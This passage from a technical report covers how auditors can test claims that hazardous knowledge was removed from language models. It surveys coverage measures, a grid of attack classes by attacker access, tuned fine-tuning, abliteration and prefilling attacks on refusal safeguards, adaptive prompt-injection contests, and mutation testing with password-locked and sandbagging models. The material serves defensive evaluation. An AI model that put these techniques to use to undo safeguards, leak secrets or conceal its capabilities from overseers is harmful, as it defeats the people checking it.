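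*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines nine coverage measures for language models. Four describe attention. They summarise the output of an attention component, which is a list of numbers, by a statistic such as its mean or variance, divide the range of that statistic into sections, and count the sections that the tests reach. Three measures count strongly active neurons, and two track how uncertain the model is about the text it is producing. When these measures guided test generation, an average of 76% of the tests drew an untruthful or toxic answer from LLaMA2-7B and 49% did from Vicuna, compared with averages of 57% and 43% for competing methods. The competing methods included one that chose at random, so the margin over the best competitor was probably smaller.

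Ren and colleagues ran the control that was missing from the jailbreak study. They made small changes to ordinary texts and separated the changes that made the model answer wrongly from those that didn't. If neuron coverage were sensitive to errors, the first group should have added much more coverage than the second, but it added only 0.32% more. Nearly all the extra coverage came from the texts being new, whether or not the model got them wrong.

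Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It ranked sets of texts in the expected order of variety in 44 of 56 cases, and in the expected order of balance between categories in 30 of 33. Kim and colleagues warn against treating such agreement as proof of a good coverage measure, because coverage and diversity are different. An auditor could still use neuron coverage to notice that 500 prompts are rewordings of the same 50.

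In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 variants from 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. When the changes were random, 15.89% of the variants made the model give a wrong answer. Keeping the variants that raised neuron coverage alone, and altering those further, increased this to only 16.04%. Combining neuron coverage with two related measures, which register activations outside the range seen in training, increased it to 20.45%. That gain is useful for finding errors, but the tasks were ordinary ones such as classifying news stories, so the experiment did not test whether coverage helps to find knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

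### The case against neuron coverage

The most thorough criticism of neuron coverage comes from research on models that classify images or steer cars. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard algorithms for making images that a network gets wrong, and added a term that raises coverage by pushing inactive neurons to fire. They then generated 2,095 test sets, containing more than 200,000 images, for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn that making neuron coverage the goal of testing can sacrifice things that matter more, though they don't call the measure useless.

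Coverage may have had little to do with why earlier results looked better. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults found in high-coverage testing mainly to the accompanying search for adversarial inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication with nine models, also found fewer defects with coverage-driven tests than with attacks that use the model's gradients to work out how to change an input to cause an error. Neither finding contradicts the jailbreak result outright, because there coverage only helped to choose among prompts that were already attacks.

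Another weakness of neuron coverage as a measure of an attack suite is that it usually counts neurons one at a time, although a capability may depend on a combination of them. Pei and colleagues describe a network that distinguishes faces from cars but mistakes a clown for a car. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. Testing the network on an ordinary face and a red car would activate both neurons without revealing the mistake, just as the two tests of the restaurant program ran every line and missed the bug. Similarly, harmless biology questions might activate every neuron involved in a suppressed capability without eliciting it.

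The other weakness of neuron coverage is that it is measured on a fixed model, while a tampering attack changes the model. A count of the neurons that fired in the original model therefore doesn't show whether anyone tried fine-tuning it.

### A grid of attacks and access

A list of attack classes can be more useful to an auditor. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sorts published attacks into three broad groups: fine-tuning, edits to the activations or weights without fine-tuning, and prompts. The last group includes prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The auditor can then make a grid with classes like these on one axis and the attacker's access on the other.

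The grid below shows results from a hypothetical audit. The developer has applied unlearning to a model, sells access to it along with a fine-tuning service, and keeps the weights private. Each percentage is the highest score an attack reached on the questions named in the claim, and any score above 33% counts as recovery.

| Attack class | Attacker can only send text | Attacker can also use the fine-tuning service | Attacker holds the weights |
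|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, translation, invented scenarios | Tested, 27% | Untested | Out of scope |
| Automated search for an effective input | Tested, 28% | Untested | Out of scope |
| Prefilling | Untested | Untested | Out of scope |
| Fine-tuning | Out of scope | Tested, 30% | Out of scope |
| Editing weights or activations without fine-tuning | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

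Each cell stands for everything an attacker with that access could do with that class of attack. For example, a customer of the fine-tuning service could fine-tune the model and then send it translated questions. The 27% in the first column therefore isn't enough to determine the result for the cell to its right.

The auditor should mark a cell "tested" only after running at least one attack of that class with that access, and should record the settings, the budget and the best score. It also helps to record the topics and languages, since a cell tested only with English questions about viruses leaves out other topics and languages. "Out of scope" means that the attacker described in the claim could not carry out the attack, as with fine-tuning by someone who can only send text. Every other cell is "untested", including those for attacks that the auditor thought too expensive, unlikely to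 work, or too similar to something already tried.

Auditors will be tempted to move some of these into "out of scope" because it makes the audit look more complete. To prevent this, they should cite the words in the claim that exclude each out-of-scope cell. An out-of-scope mark is also valid only while the attacker's access stays the same. If this developer published the weights, all five cells in the last column would become untested.

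Seven of the fifteen cells are in scope here, and the auditor tested three of them, so coverage is 43%. As long as the rows and columns stay fixed, this figure has the properties that Kim and colleagues ask for: it can't fall when the auditor runs another attack, it doesn't depend on the order of the attacks, and its maximum is 100%. But it is easy to manipulate. Merging the rows for automated search and prefilling would raise it to 60% with no new attacks, because the search already done would fill the merged cell in the first column. The developer and auditor should therefore agree on the rows before testing starts, and the report should include the whole grid, not just the percentage.

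Even a grid filled in honestly overstates the evidence if attacks in different cells exploit the same weakness and so fail together. When someone invents a new class of attack, the auditor has to add a row, which rightly lowers coverage.

### An empty cell in published research

Kuo and colleagues found a gap of this kind in work on two safeguards, TAR and SEAM. Both are meant to stop fine-tuning from undoing refusal in models with published weights. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the model and rewards it for still refusing afterwards. SEAM trains the model so that any later fine-tuning on harmful material also damages its general abilities.

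Both designs assume that an attacker would need to fine-tune the model. But a model that only refuses to answer can be made to answer without new training, and researchers already knew of easier methods. These included prefilling and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusal. According to Kuo and colleagues, nobody had systematically tested either attack against these safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can carry out both attacks, so their cells on a grid for these models would have been in scope but empty.

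They filled the cells using versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate against SEAM from 0% to 96%. The same attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model without either safeguard, so SEAM gave almost no protection against it. TAR did better, with abliteration raising the rate from 4% to 62%, but TAR also damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Prefilling was much weaker, succeeding 7% of the time against SEAM and 13% against TAR.

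The 96% success rate is generous because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as a success if any version drew a harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers, so it had up to 96 chances per request to make a mistake in the attacker's favour. But a single version, chosen in advance on separate requests, still succeeded on 84% of requests, so the safeguard clearly failed.

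This experiment tested refusal, not missing knowledge, so it doesn't show how well abliteration would work against unlearning. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open models will require eliminating the harmful knowledge. The lesson for an audit of removal is that resistance to an attack that takes many resources doesn't guarantee resistance to a different class of attack that takes few.

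A defence can also weaken abliteration without weakening fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues devised a defence that trains a model to resist abliteration. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, it cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded about 77% of the time, as it had before. An auditor who tested only abliteration would have seen a large improvement and missed the remaining vulnerability to fine-tuning.

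Coverage exposes omissions like these, but it does not measure how strong the attacks in the filled cells are. An auditor could mark a cell "tested" after trying a single preselected version of abliteration or after having five versions to choose from. On HarmBench, a third set of requests, the single version succeeded against SEAM 8% of the time, while the choice of five raised the rate to 90%.

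## How hard to run each attack, and when to stop

A filled cell in the grid shows that somebody tried an attack, but the attempt may have been weak. Kuo and colleagues got very different results with one version of a weight edit than with a choice of five, and fine-tuning has many more settings. If the learning rate is too low for the model, the weights hardly change, and if it is too high, the model can no longer write coherent text. The number of steps, the amount of data and the format of the examples matter too.

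Chance also affects whether an attack works. Training starts from a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples, and most models generate text partly at random. The same attack can therefore fail once and work the next time. If an auditor runs one attack once, with settings copied from someone else's paper, and it fails, the settings may have been wrong for this model.

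### Tuning each attack to each model

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured what tampering attacks achieve when the attacker searches for good settings. They ran nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five models with published defences. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful requests with compliant answers. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text, to test whether safeguards wear away by accident. The ninth left the weights unchanged and searched for an input, made of numbers instead of words, that would get the model to comply.

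Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. A search program chose the settings for each trial based on earlier results. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 1,000, and training could last between 16 and 1,024 steps. After each trial, another language model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the attacked model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They also tested general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, then reported the highest harmfulness score among the rest. Tuning the ninth attack would have taken too much compute, so they ran it at one fixed setting. It had comparatively little effect on the larger models, but that is weaker evidence of their resistance than a failure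 after 40 trials would have been.

The cap on lost ability keeps the search from selecting broken models. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful under one attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have been of little use to anyone. An audit of removal needs the cap less if it counts correct answers, because a broken model rarely gets hard questions right.

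For every model, including the five with defences, at least one attack within the cap raised harmfulness above 0.74. The most effective attack trained the model on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak prompt. It gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, so an auditor who ran only this attack would have underestimated the danger of the other seven. TAR, one of the defences that Kuo and colleagues tested, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% without it.

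Because these experiments tested refusal rather than missing knowledge, the 0.74 figure doesn't show how often a well-tuned attack would restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. Tuning probably matters for unlearned models too, since an attacker fine-tunes them in much the same way, and Deeb and Roger's result against RepNoise also depended on finding the right settings.

The best score from a search over attack settings tends to be inflated, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. A model that guesses afresh in every trial on a test of 157 four-option questions will average 25%, but its best score in 40 trials will typically be about 32%. An auditor who reports the best trial should run an equally long search on the reference model, or choose the settings on one half of the questions and report the score on the other.

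### One defence, two budgets

Hossain and colleagues also examined a defence called Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. They first weakened one of their fine-tuning attacks by limiting it to 64 steps and to data with only 2% harmful examples, then searched for its best settings. Next, they tuned Booster's settings against that attack. Finally, they searched again for the best settings for both the weakened and full-strength attacks, using the defended model.

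On Qwen3-8B, the tuned Booster defence cut harmfulness under the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 for both defences on all three models in this experiment. A paper that reported only the weakened attack could have presented Booster as a near-complete success.

The weakened attack is still a reasonable test for some claims. A customer of a fine-tuning service may have to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones to get past the company's checks. A defence that holds against such a customer is useful, even though someone who has downloaded the weights can train on harmful examples without hiding them.

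Some ways of increasing the attack budget don't help. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the harmful training data from 64 examples to 3,000, which raised the best harmfulness scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Adding more training algorithms to the search didn't improve the attack.

### A developer attacks its own model

OpenAI had far more resources than most auditors when it attacked gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of up to seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

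The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system. One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its other abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find errors planted in laboratory protocols. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked version scored above the expert baseline. The attacked version still did worse than the experts at debugging protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three.

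The biology result is informative partly because the attack clearly worked. It removed the refusals and raised several scores, so the remaining gap to the experts is some evidence of a real limit.

The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking contests, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. It solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Three further methods each added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from poor use of time and tools, not from gaps in hacking knowledge. Better software around the model might fix some of these failures, and the researchers list their simple tools among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

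They also fitted a curve to the existing scores and estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set by repetition alone. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. An attack budget should therefore specify how much effort and risk each attempt involves for the attacker, as well as the number of attempts.

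OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. After the same training against refusal, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The reduction therefore seems to have had little effect. But Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the filtered documents, which is the most direct way to restore missing knowledge, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further.

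A developer can run such a test with expertise and equipment that outsiders lack. It also has an interest in the result, and here the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### Attempts that build on earlier ones

For input attacks, the budget is largely the number of attempts, and it matters a lot whether the attacker learns from them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), language models attack other language models that are working as assistants. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker controls some text that the assistant will read, such as an email, and tries to make the assistant reveal a secret or approve something it shouldn't. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees how the assistant responded to each attempt, but the assistant starts every round with no memory of the earlier ones.

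Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The table shows the share that the attacker had won by the end of each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
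| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

An evaluation that stopped after one round would have found success rates of 0% to 1%, but over 15 rounds they were 7.9% to 16.8%. (Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.) The overall rate was still rising when the contests ended. The assistants had been given the secrets, so these results don't concern removed knowledge, but they show that a single attempt can greatly understate how often an input attack succeeds.

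Part of the increase could come from having more tries. To separate this from learning, Jain and colleagues ran 72 contests on three scenarios, with 15 attempts per contest. In half of the contests, the attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and it won 13 of those 36. It won none of the 36 in which it couldn't see them.

The choice of attacker also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 17. Some of the difference may come from willingness rather than skill, because models sometimes refuse to write attacks. When the researchers replayed sequences of inputs that had already succeeded against the same model, only 67% of the replays worked, so an auditor who tries a proven attack only once could easily miss a weakness.

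### Plotting recovery against budget

A single score doesn't show how much effort the attack took. A budget curve plots the best result so far against effort, measured in training steps, examples, attempts or money. For removed knowledge, the result would be accuracy on the questions named in the claim. The auditor can mark the budget that the claim allows and add the reference model's curve, which helps show whether the attack recovered the capability or taught it anew.

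Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that testing a model only before and after an attack throws away useful information. A model that resists for 400 steps and then collapses is harder to misuse than one that collapses at step 50, even if both finish with the same score. They define a tamper resistance score at each step t:

TRS(t) = (1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio at step t) × (general ability at step t)

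General ability is the model's average accuracy on three tests of ordinary knowledge and reasoning. Multiplying by it prevents a model from scoring well by becoming useless. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under the curve of this score over the whole attack. The published values range from 0.145 to 0.358, which are consistent with a scale where the whole attack has length 1, which would make the TRI equal to the average score.

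For example, suppose two models keep a general ability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack. Each scores 25% on WMDP-Bio until it collapses and 65% afterwards, so its tamper resistance score falls from 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 to 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21. If the first model collapses at step 50, its integral is

(50 × 0.45 + 450 × 0.21) / 500 = 0.23

If the second collapses at step 400, its integral is

(400 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.21) / 500 = 0.40

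A test at the end of the attack would have scored them equally.

The integral is less useful for deciding whether a capability is gone. An attacker who can run 500 steps gets the knowledge from either model, and the average doesn't show the step at which that happens. The first factor also rises when accuracy falls below chance, which is not evidence of removal. The version of Llama 3 defended with TAR averaged 0.917 on this factor, which corresponds to about 8% accuracy. It came last overall only because its general ability had collapsed too.

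Dahlgren and Muhamed's rankings also call for some caution. They tested 11 models with 100 questions per benchmark. They used a single learning rate, so they did not search for the best attack on each model. Halving the batch size changed the integral for Llama 3.1 by 0.022, more than four times the 0.005 advantage that the best defended version of Llama 3 had over undefended Llama 3.1.

In their experiments, accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered during an attack. An attacker can save a copy of the model at any step and keep the best one. An auditor should therefore plot the best accuracy reached so far as well as the final accuracy, counting only copies whose loss of general ability stays within a stated limit.

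### When to stop

If the claim allows the attacker 1,000 training examples and 100 hours of computing, the auditor should be prepared to use at least that much on each important attack. The auditor can stop early if an attack is confirmed to recover the capability, because that refutes the claim, but can't confirm the claim early just because results have leveled off. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, attackers had won 12 contests against Claude Opus 4.6 by the third round and only 13 by the fifth, but they had won 23 by the tenth.

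A claim that the knowledge is entirely absent gives auditors no attack budget at which to stop. Fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, has the same problem because a fuzzer can run forever. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches of the program in 15 minutes. An auditor could similarly stop tuning an attack when the last 20 trials have raised the best accuracy by less than the margin of error. Reaching that point shows that this way of searching has stopped producing improvements, which is a reason to try a different attack but only weak evidence that no attack would work.

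Two statistical methods seem to offer something firmer.

The first is the rule of three. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance, q, of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. The largest q for which this is still at least 5% satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

and for large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%.

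An attacker can try more than once, so even a 1% success rate may not be reassuring. At that rate, somebody who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep an attacker with 1,000 attempts below a 5% chance of any success, the rate would have to be about 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000. By the rule of three, the auditor would need 60,000 attempts without a success to support a rate that low.

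The second method asks how much unfamiliar behaviour remains. It comes from the codebreaking work of Alan Turing, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, and carries his name and that of his colleague I. J. Good. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing by treating a program's behaviours like species in a forest. If an ecologist keeps finding species that have appeared only once, there are probably others still to find. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample belongs to an unseen species is

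(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images, and counted each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 447/63,600,000, or seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about eight in ten million. The fuzzer had found no crash. A first crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input would cause one should also be no higher than about eight in ten million.

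The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit on the crash rate from the same 24 hours of testing, about 2.4 in 100 million. The Good-Turing estimate is useful instead for showing whether the testing is still finding new behaviour.

An auditor could estimate the chance that the next attack prompt will draw a new kind of reply by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of prompts tried. Suppose that 2,000 prompts all fail and the auditor sorts the model's replies into kinds, such as refusals, gibberish and various sorts of wrong answer. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the chance is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The estimate depends heavily on the sorting, however. If the auditor puts every reply into a single "failure" category, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero.

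The formula can also fail when one test reveals several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which 1,021 pieces of code have each run exactly once after 100 tests. The formula gives 1,021/100, or more than 10, which is impossible for a probability. All those pieces of code ran in three of the tests, so Lee and Böhme count those three tests instead and get 3/100. In their experiments, testers who used the older method to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time.

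### Why these limits don't bind an attacker

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate apply only if the next attempt is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. They therefore don't cover other inputs an attacker could generate.

In Jain and colleagues' experiment with the attacker's memory, the attacker without a history lost all 36 contests, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 8%. The attacker with a history won 36% of its contests on the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts. The 8% limit was valid for the first attacker but far too low for the second.

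More attempts of the same kind wouldn't solve this. If an auditor's software rewrites dangerous questions in 30,000 ways and every one fails, the upper limit on the success rate of prompts from that software is one in 10,000. But an attacker might use a style that the software never produces and that works one time in five, and the 30,000 failures contain no information about that style. The Good-Turing estimate has the same limitation, because it can't account for a kind of reply that the auditor's prompts can never draw out. Prompting also can't put an upper limit on what fine-tuning would recover, however many prompts the auditor tries.

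The estimates can be wrong even without a second attacker, because a good search changes its behaviour in response to what it finds. When Böhme used ten minutes of fuzzing to forecast how much of libjpeg-turbo's code the fuzzer would have run after 15 minutes, the forecast was 71.7% and the true figure was 83.3%. In a paper for the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the usual estimates substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts in this way, so a tester who relied on them would stop too soon. Tuned fine-tuning attacks and attackers that learn from replies also adapt, so 40 failed trials of a guided search don't justify an upper limit of 3/40.

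The limits do work when the people of concern behave like the sample, so they are a sound way to test a claim about ordinary users. If an auditor draws 30,000 requests at random from a model's real traffic and none of the replies reveals the removed knowledge, then probably fewer than one in 10,000 replies in that traffic reveal it. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give up to 100 such replies a day.

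When the threat is a determined attacker, neither limit can replace the detection probability. An auditor can't estimate that probability from failed attacks on a model that may or may not still have the capability.

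## Scoring an attack suite by mutation testing

An auditor can estimate the detection probability by running the suite on models known to have a hidden capability and counting how often the attacks bring it out. Software engineers have checked their tests in much the same way since the 1970s, by deliberately adding small faults to a program and counting how many the tests catch.

### Deliberate faults in a small program

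*An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, by Jia and Harman, traces the method to Lipton's 1971 student paper and several papers from the late 1970s, including *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The tester first confirms that the program passes all its tests. A tool then makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. The tests kill a mutant if at least one gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. Otherwise the mutant survives.

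The restaurant program from the discussion of coverage passed two tests, both with a bill of 60 and four guests. Here is how five mutants do on them:

| Change to the program | With a birthday (should be 20) | Without one (should be 15) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if birthday` becomes `if not birthday` | 15 | 20 | Killed |
| `guests - 1` becomes `guests + 1` | 12 | 15 | Killed |
| `bill / guests` becomes `bill * guests` | 180 | 240 | Killed |
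| `bill / guests` becomes `bill // guests`, which drops any fraction | 20 | 15 | Survived |
| `return each` becomes `return abs(each)`, which drops any minus sign | 20 | 15 | Survived |

No sensible test could kill the last mutant, because nobody's share of a restaurant bill is negative. It is an equivalent mutant, a copy with different text but the same behaviour as the original. The mutation score leaves such copies out:

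mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The score here is 3 / (5 − 1), or 0.75. The two tests had reached 100% branch coverage, so the score shows a weakness that coverage did not. A third test, splitting a bill of 50 among four guests, kills the fourth mutant (which gives 12 instead of 12.5) and raises the score to 1.

The program still crashes when someone dines alone on their birthday. All five mutants alter existing code, but this bug is a missing check, so the tests could kill all five without exposing it.

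No program can identify all equivalent mutants, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 5% to 20% of the mutants that tools generate. Leaving them in the count makes the tests look worse than they are, but testers are more tempted to dismiss a difficult mutant as equivalent, which makes the tests look better than they are.

### Why small faults might stand for large ones

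Real faults are often more complicated than one wrong symbol. Mutation testing therefore depends on two assumptions, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) examine in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The competent programmer hypothesis is that competent programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct. The coupling effect is that tests which catch all the simple faults also tend to catch complex ones.

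Decent evidence supports coupling among artificial faults. Jia and Harman report experiments by Offutt in which tests designed to kill single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. This makes sense because a mutant with two changes survives only if the tests miss both changes or the changes cancel out.

Budd and colleagues tested their own tool on 11 programs containing 25 real errors from earlier research. An expert who knew the errors tried to write tests that killed every mutant but left the errors hidden, and managed this for only five of them. Branch testing alone would have caught just eight of the 25. Three of the five were omissions (a missing path, a missing statement and a missing condition), like the bug in the restaurant program. Ordinary testers would probably have exposed more errors, since they wouldn't have been trying to avoid them.

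Budd and colleagues also used the experiments to improve the tool. They noticed that many errors came from programmers forgetting that a Fortran loop always runs at least once, so they added a type of mutant that forced testers to consider this.

### Telling mutants apart

A mutation score can be high because one test kills everything. Shin, Yoo and Bae (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Diversity-aware Mutation Adequacy Criterion*, give an example with four mutants and three tests:

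| | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | Killed | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Test B | Survived | Survived | Killed | Killed |
| Test C | Survived | Killed | Survived | Killed |

Test A alone gives a mutation score of 1. Their stricter distinguishing criterion also requires that no two mutants are killed by exactly the same tests. Its score is the number of different kill patterns divided by the number of programs, including the original, which no test kills. Test A produces two patterns among five programs, for a score of 0.4. Adding test B raises the score to 0.6, and adding test C raises it to 1.

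Shin and colleagues compared the criteria on 352 real faults from five Java applications, building up to 1,000 sets of tests per fault for each criterion. Sets that killed every mutant the available tests could kill detected the real fault 87.7% of the time on average. Sets that also distinguished the mutants from one another detected it 94.3% of the time, but needed 1.56 times as many tests. Enlarging the first kind of set to the same size raised its detection rate to 90.2%, so more than a third of the gain came from having more tests.

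The paper's summary reports that the stricter criterion detects 1.33 times more faults. That figure is an average of per-fault ratios, and a few very large ones (up to 14.29) raise it. The ratio of the overall detection rates is only 1.08. The stricter criterion significantly improved detection for 15.1% of the faults and significantly worsened it for none. For most of the rest, the ordinary criterion had left no room for improvement. Gains for individual faults can still be large, and Shin, Yoo and Bae (2016), in *Diversity-Aware Mutation Adequacy Criterion for Improving Fault Detection Capability*, had found one of 76.8 percentage points.

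### Carrying the method over to attacks

*AgentAssay* applies mutation scores to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. *AgentAssay* (2026) excludes equivalent mutants and also reports separate scores for changes to an agent's prompts, tools, model and context. However, its tests look for an agent that has become worse after an update, not for a capability that a developer claims to have removed. Using a mutation score to judge an attack suite is this report's proposal, as are the design rules below that have no named source. The parts correspond as follows:

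| Mutation testing | Testing an attack suite |
|---|---|
| Mutant | Planted model, which has a deliberately hidden capability |
| Test | Attack |
| Killed mutant | Planted model whose capability an attack recovers |
| Surviving mutant | Planted model whose capability every attack misses |
| Equivalent mutant | Planted model that has really lost the capability |
| Mutation score | Recovery score |

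The recovery score is

(planted models whose capability the suite recovers) / (planted models confirmed to hold the capability)

Mutation testing estimates the detection probability, d, for capabilities hidden in the same ways as the planted ones. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), a paper on AI systems in scientific research, likewise relies on a positive control (a case where the right answer is yes) to interpret an audit with mostly negative results.

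Both assumptions of mutation testing are weaker here. The competent programmer hypothesis becomes the assumption that any capability left in the audited model is hidden in much the same way as in the planted models. This is less likely to hold because developers often train a model until its score on dangerous questions falls, sometimes with particular attacks in mind, whereas programmers don't choose their mistakes to get past the tests.

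The coupling effect may even be reversed for attack suites, with combined hiding methods harder to defeat than single ones. A test can expose a program with two faults by revealing either one, but an attack on a capability hidden in two ways may have to undo both. If it must, a suite that independently undoes each with probability 0.9 recovers the capability only 81% of the time. Some of the planted models should therefore combine hiding methods.

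### Hiding a capability and proving that it is there

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Choose a strong model and a much weaker one.
2. Collect the weak model's answers to a set of prompts.
3. Collect the strong model's answers to similar prompts that contain a password.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on both sets.

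The trained model behaves like the weak model unless someone supplies the password. In the coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate poor answers from a 1-billion-parameter model.

A planted model for an audit of unlearning should also resemble the models that unlearning produces. An auditor could train one copy of the original model to process hazardous text in a scrambled way unless the password is present, and train other copies to refuse or give wrong answers. But a capability kept intact behind a password may be easier to recover than one that unlearning has partly destroyed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag, or conceal what they can do, because of their own goals or reasoning.

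The planted models should vary in how deeply they hide the capability. Hamidi and colleagues define the difficulty of a software fault as 1 minus the share of tests that trigger it. Depth can be graded the same way, so a planted capability that two out of ten attacks recover would have a depth of 0.8. The auditor should measure depth with a separate set of attacks, because choosing planted models by how they respond to the suite would largely decide the suite's score in advance. For example, discarding every model that resists the whole suite guarantees a recovery score of 1.

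Kiele and colleagues made harder mutants by showing a language model the existing tests and asking for a bug that would pass them. On one collection of programming problems, 87.7% of its attempts passed those tests but failed a much larger hidden set, which confirmed that the bugs were real. When the model wasn't shown the tests, 12.2% of its attempts succeeded. Someone who knows the attack suite could build planted models to evade it in the same way. These would help find gaps, but they should be left out of the recovery score, because they are chosen for evading the suite and would make it look weaker than it is.

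The password also shows that the capability is still there, provided the password doesn't supply the capability itself. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate this with translation from French. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to show that it can translate, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Restoring the model's weights from a saved copy isn't fair either, because that would work just as well on a model that had lost the capability completely.

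Taylor and colleagues counted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, with p < 0.05 on McNemar's test over 100 questions. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changes with the password. If the model gets 12 questions right only with the password and 2 right only without it, the gain is 10 points and p is about 0.01. With 20 and 10, the gain is still 10 points, but p is about 0.10, so the model wouldn't qualify. One of their passwords was only a formatting change. The model did better on hacking exercises when its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of four.

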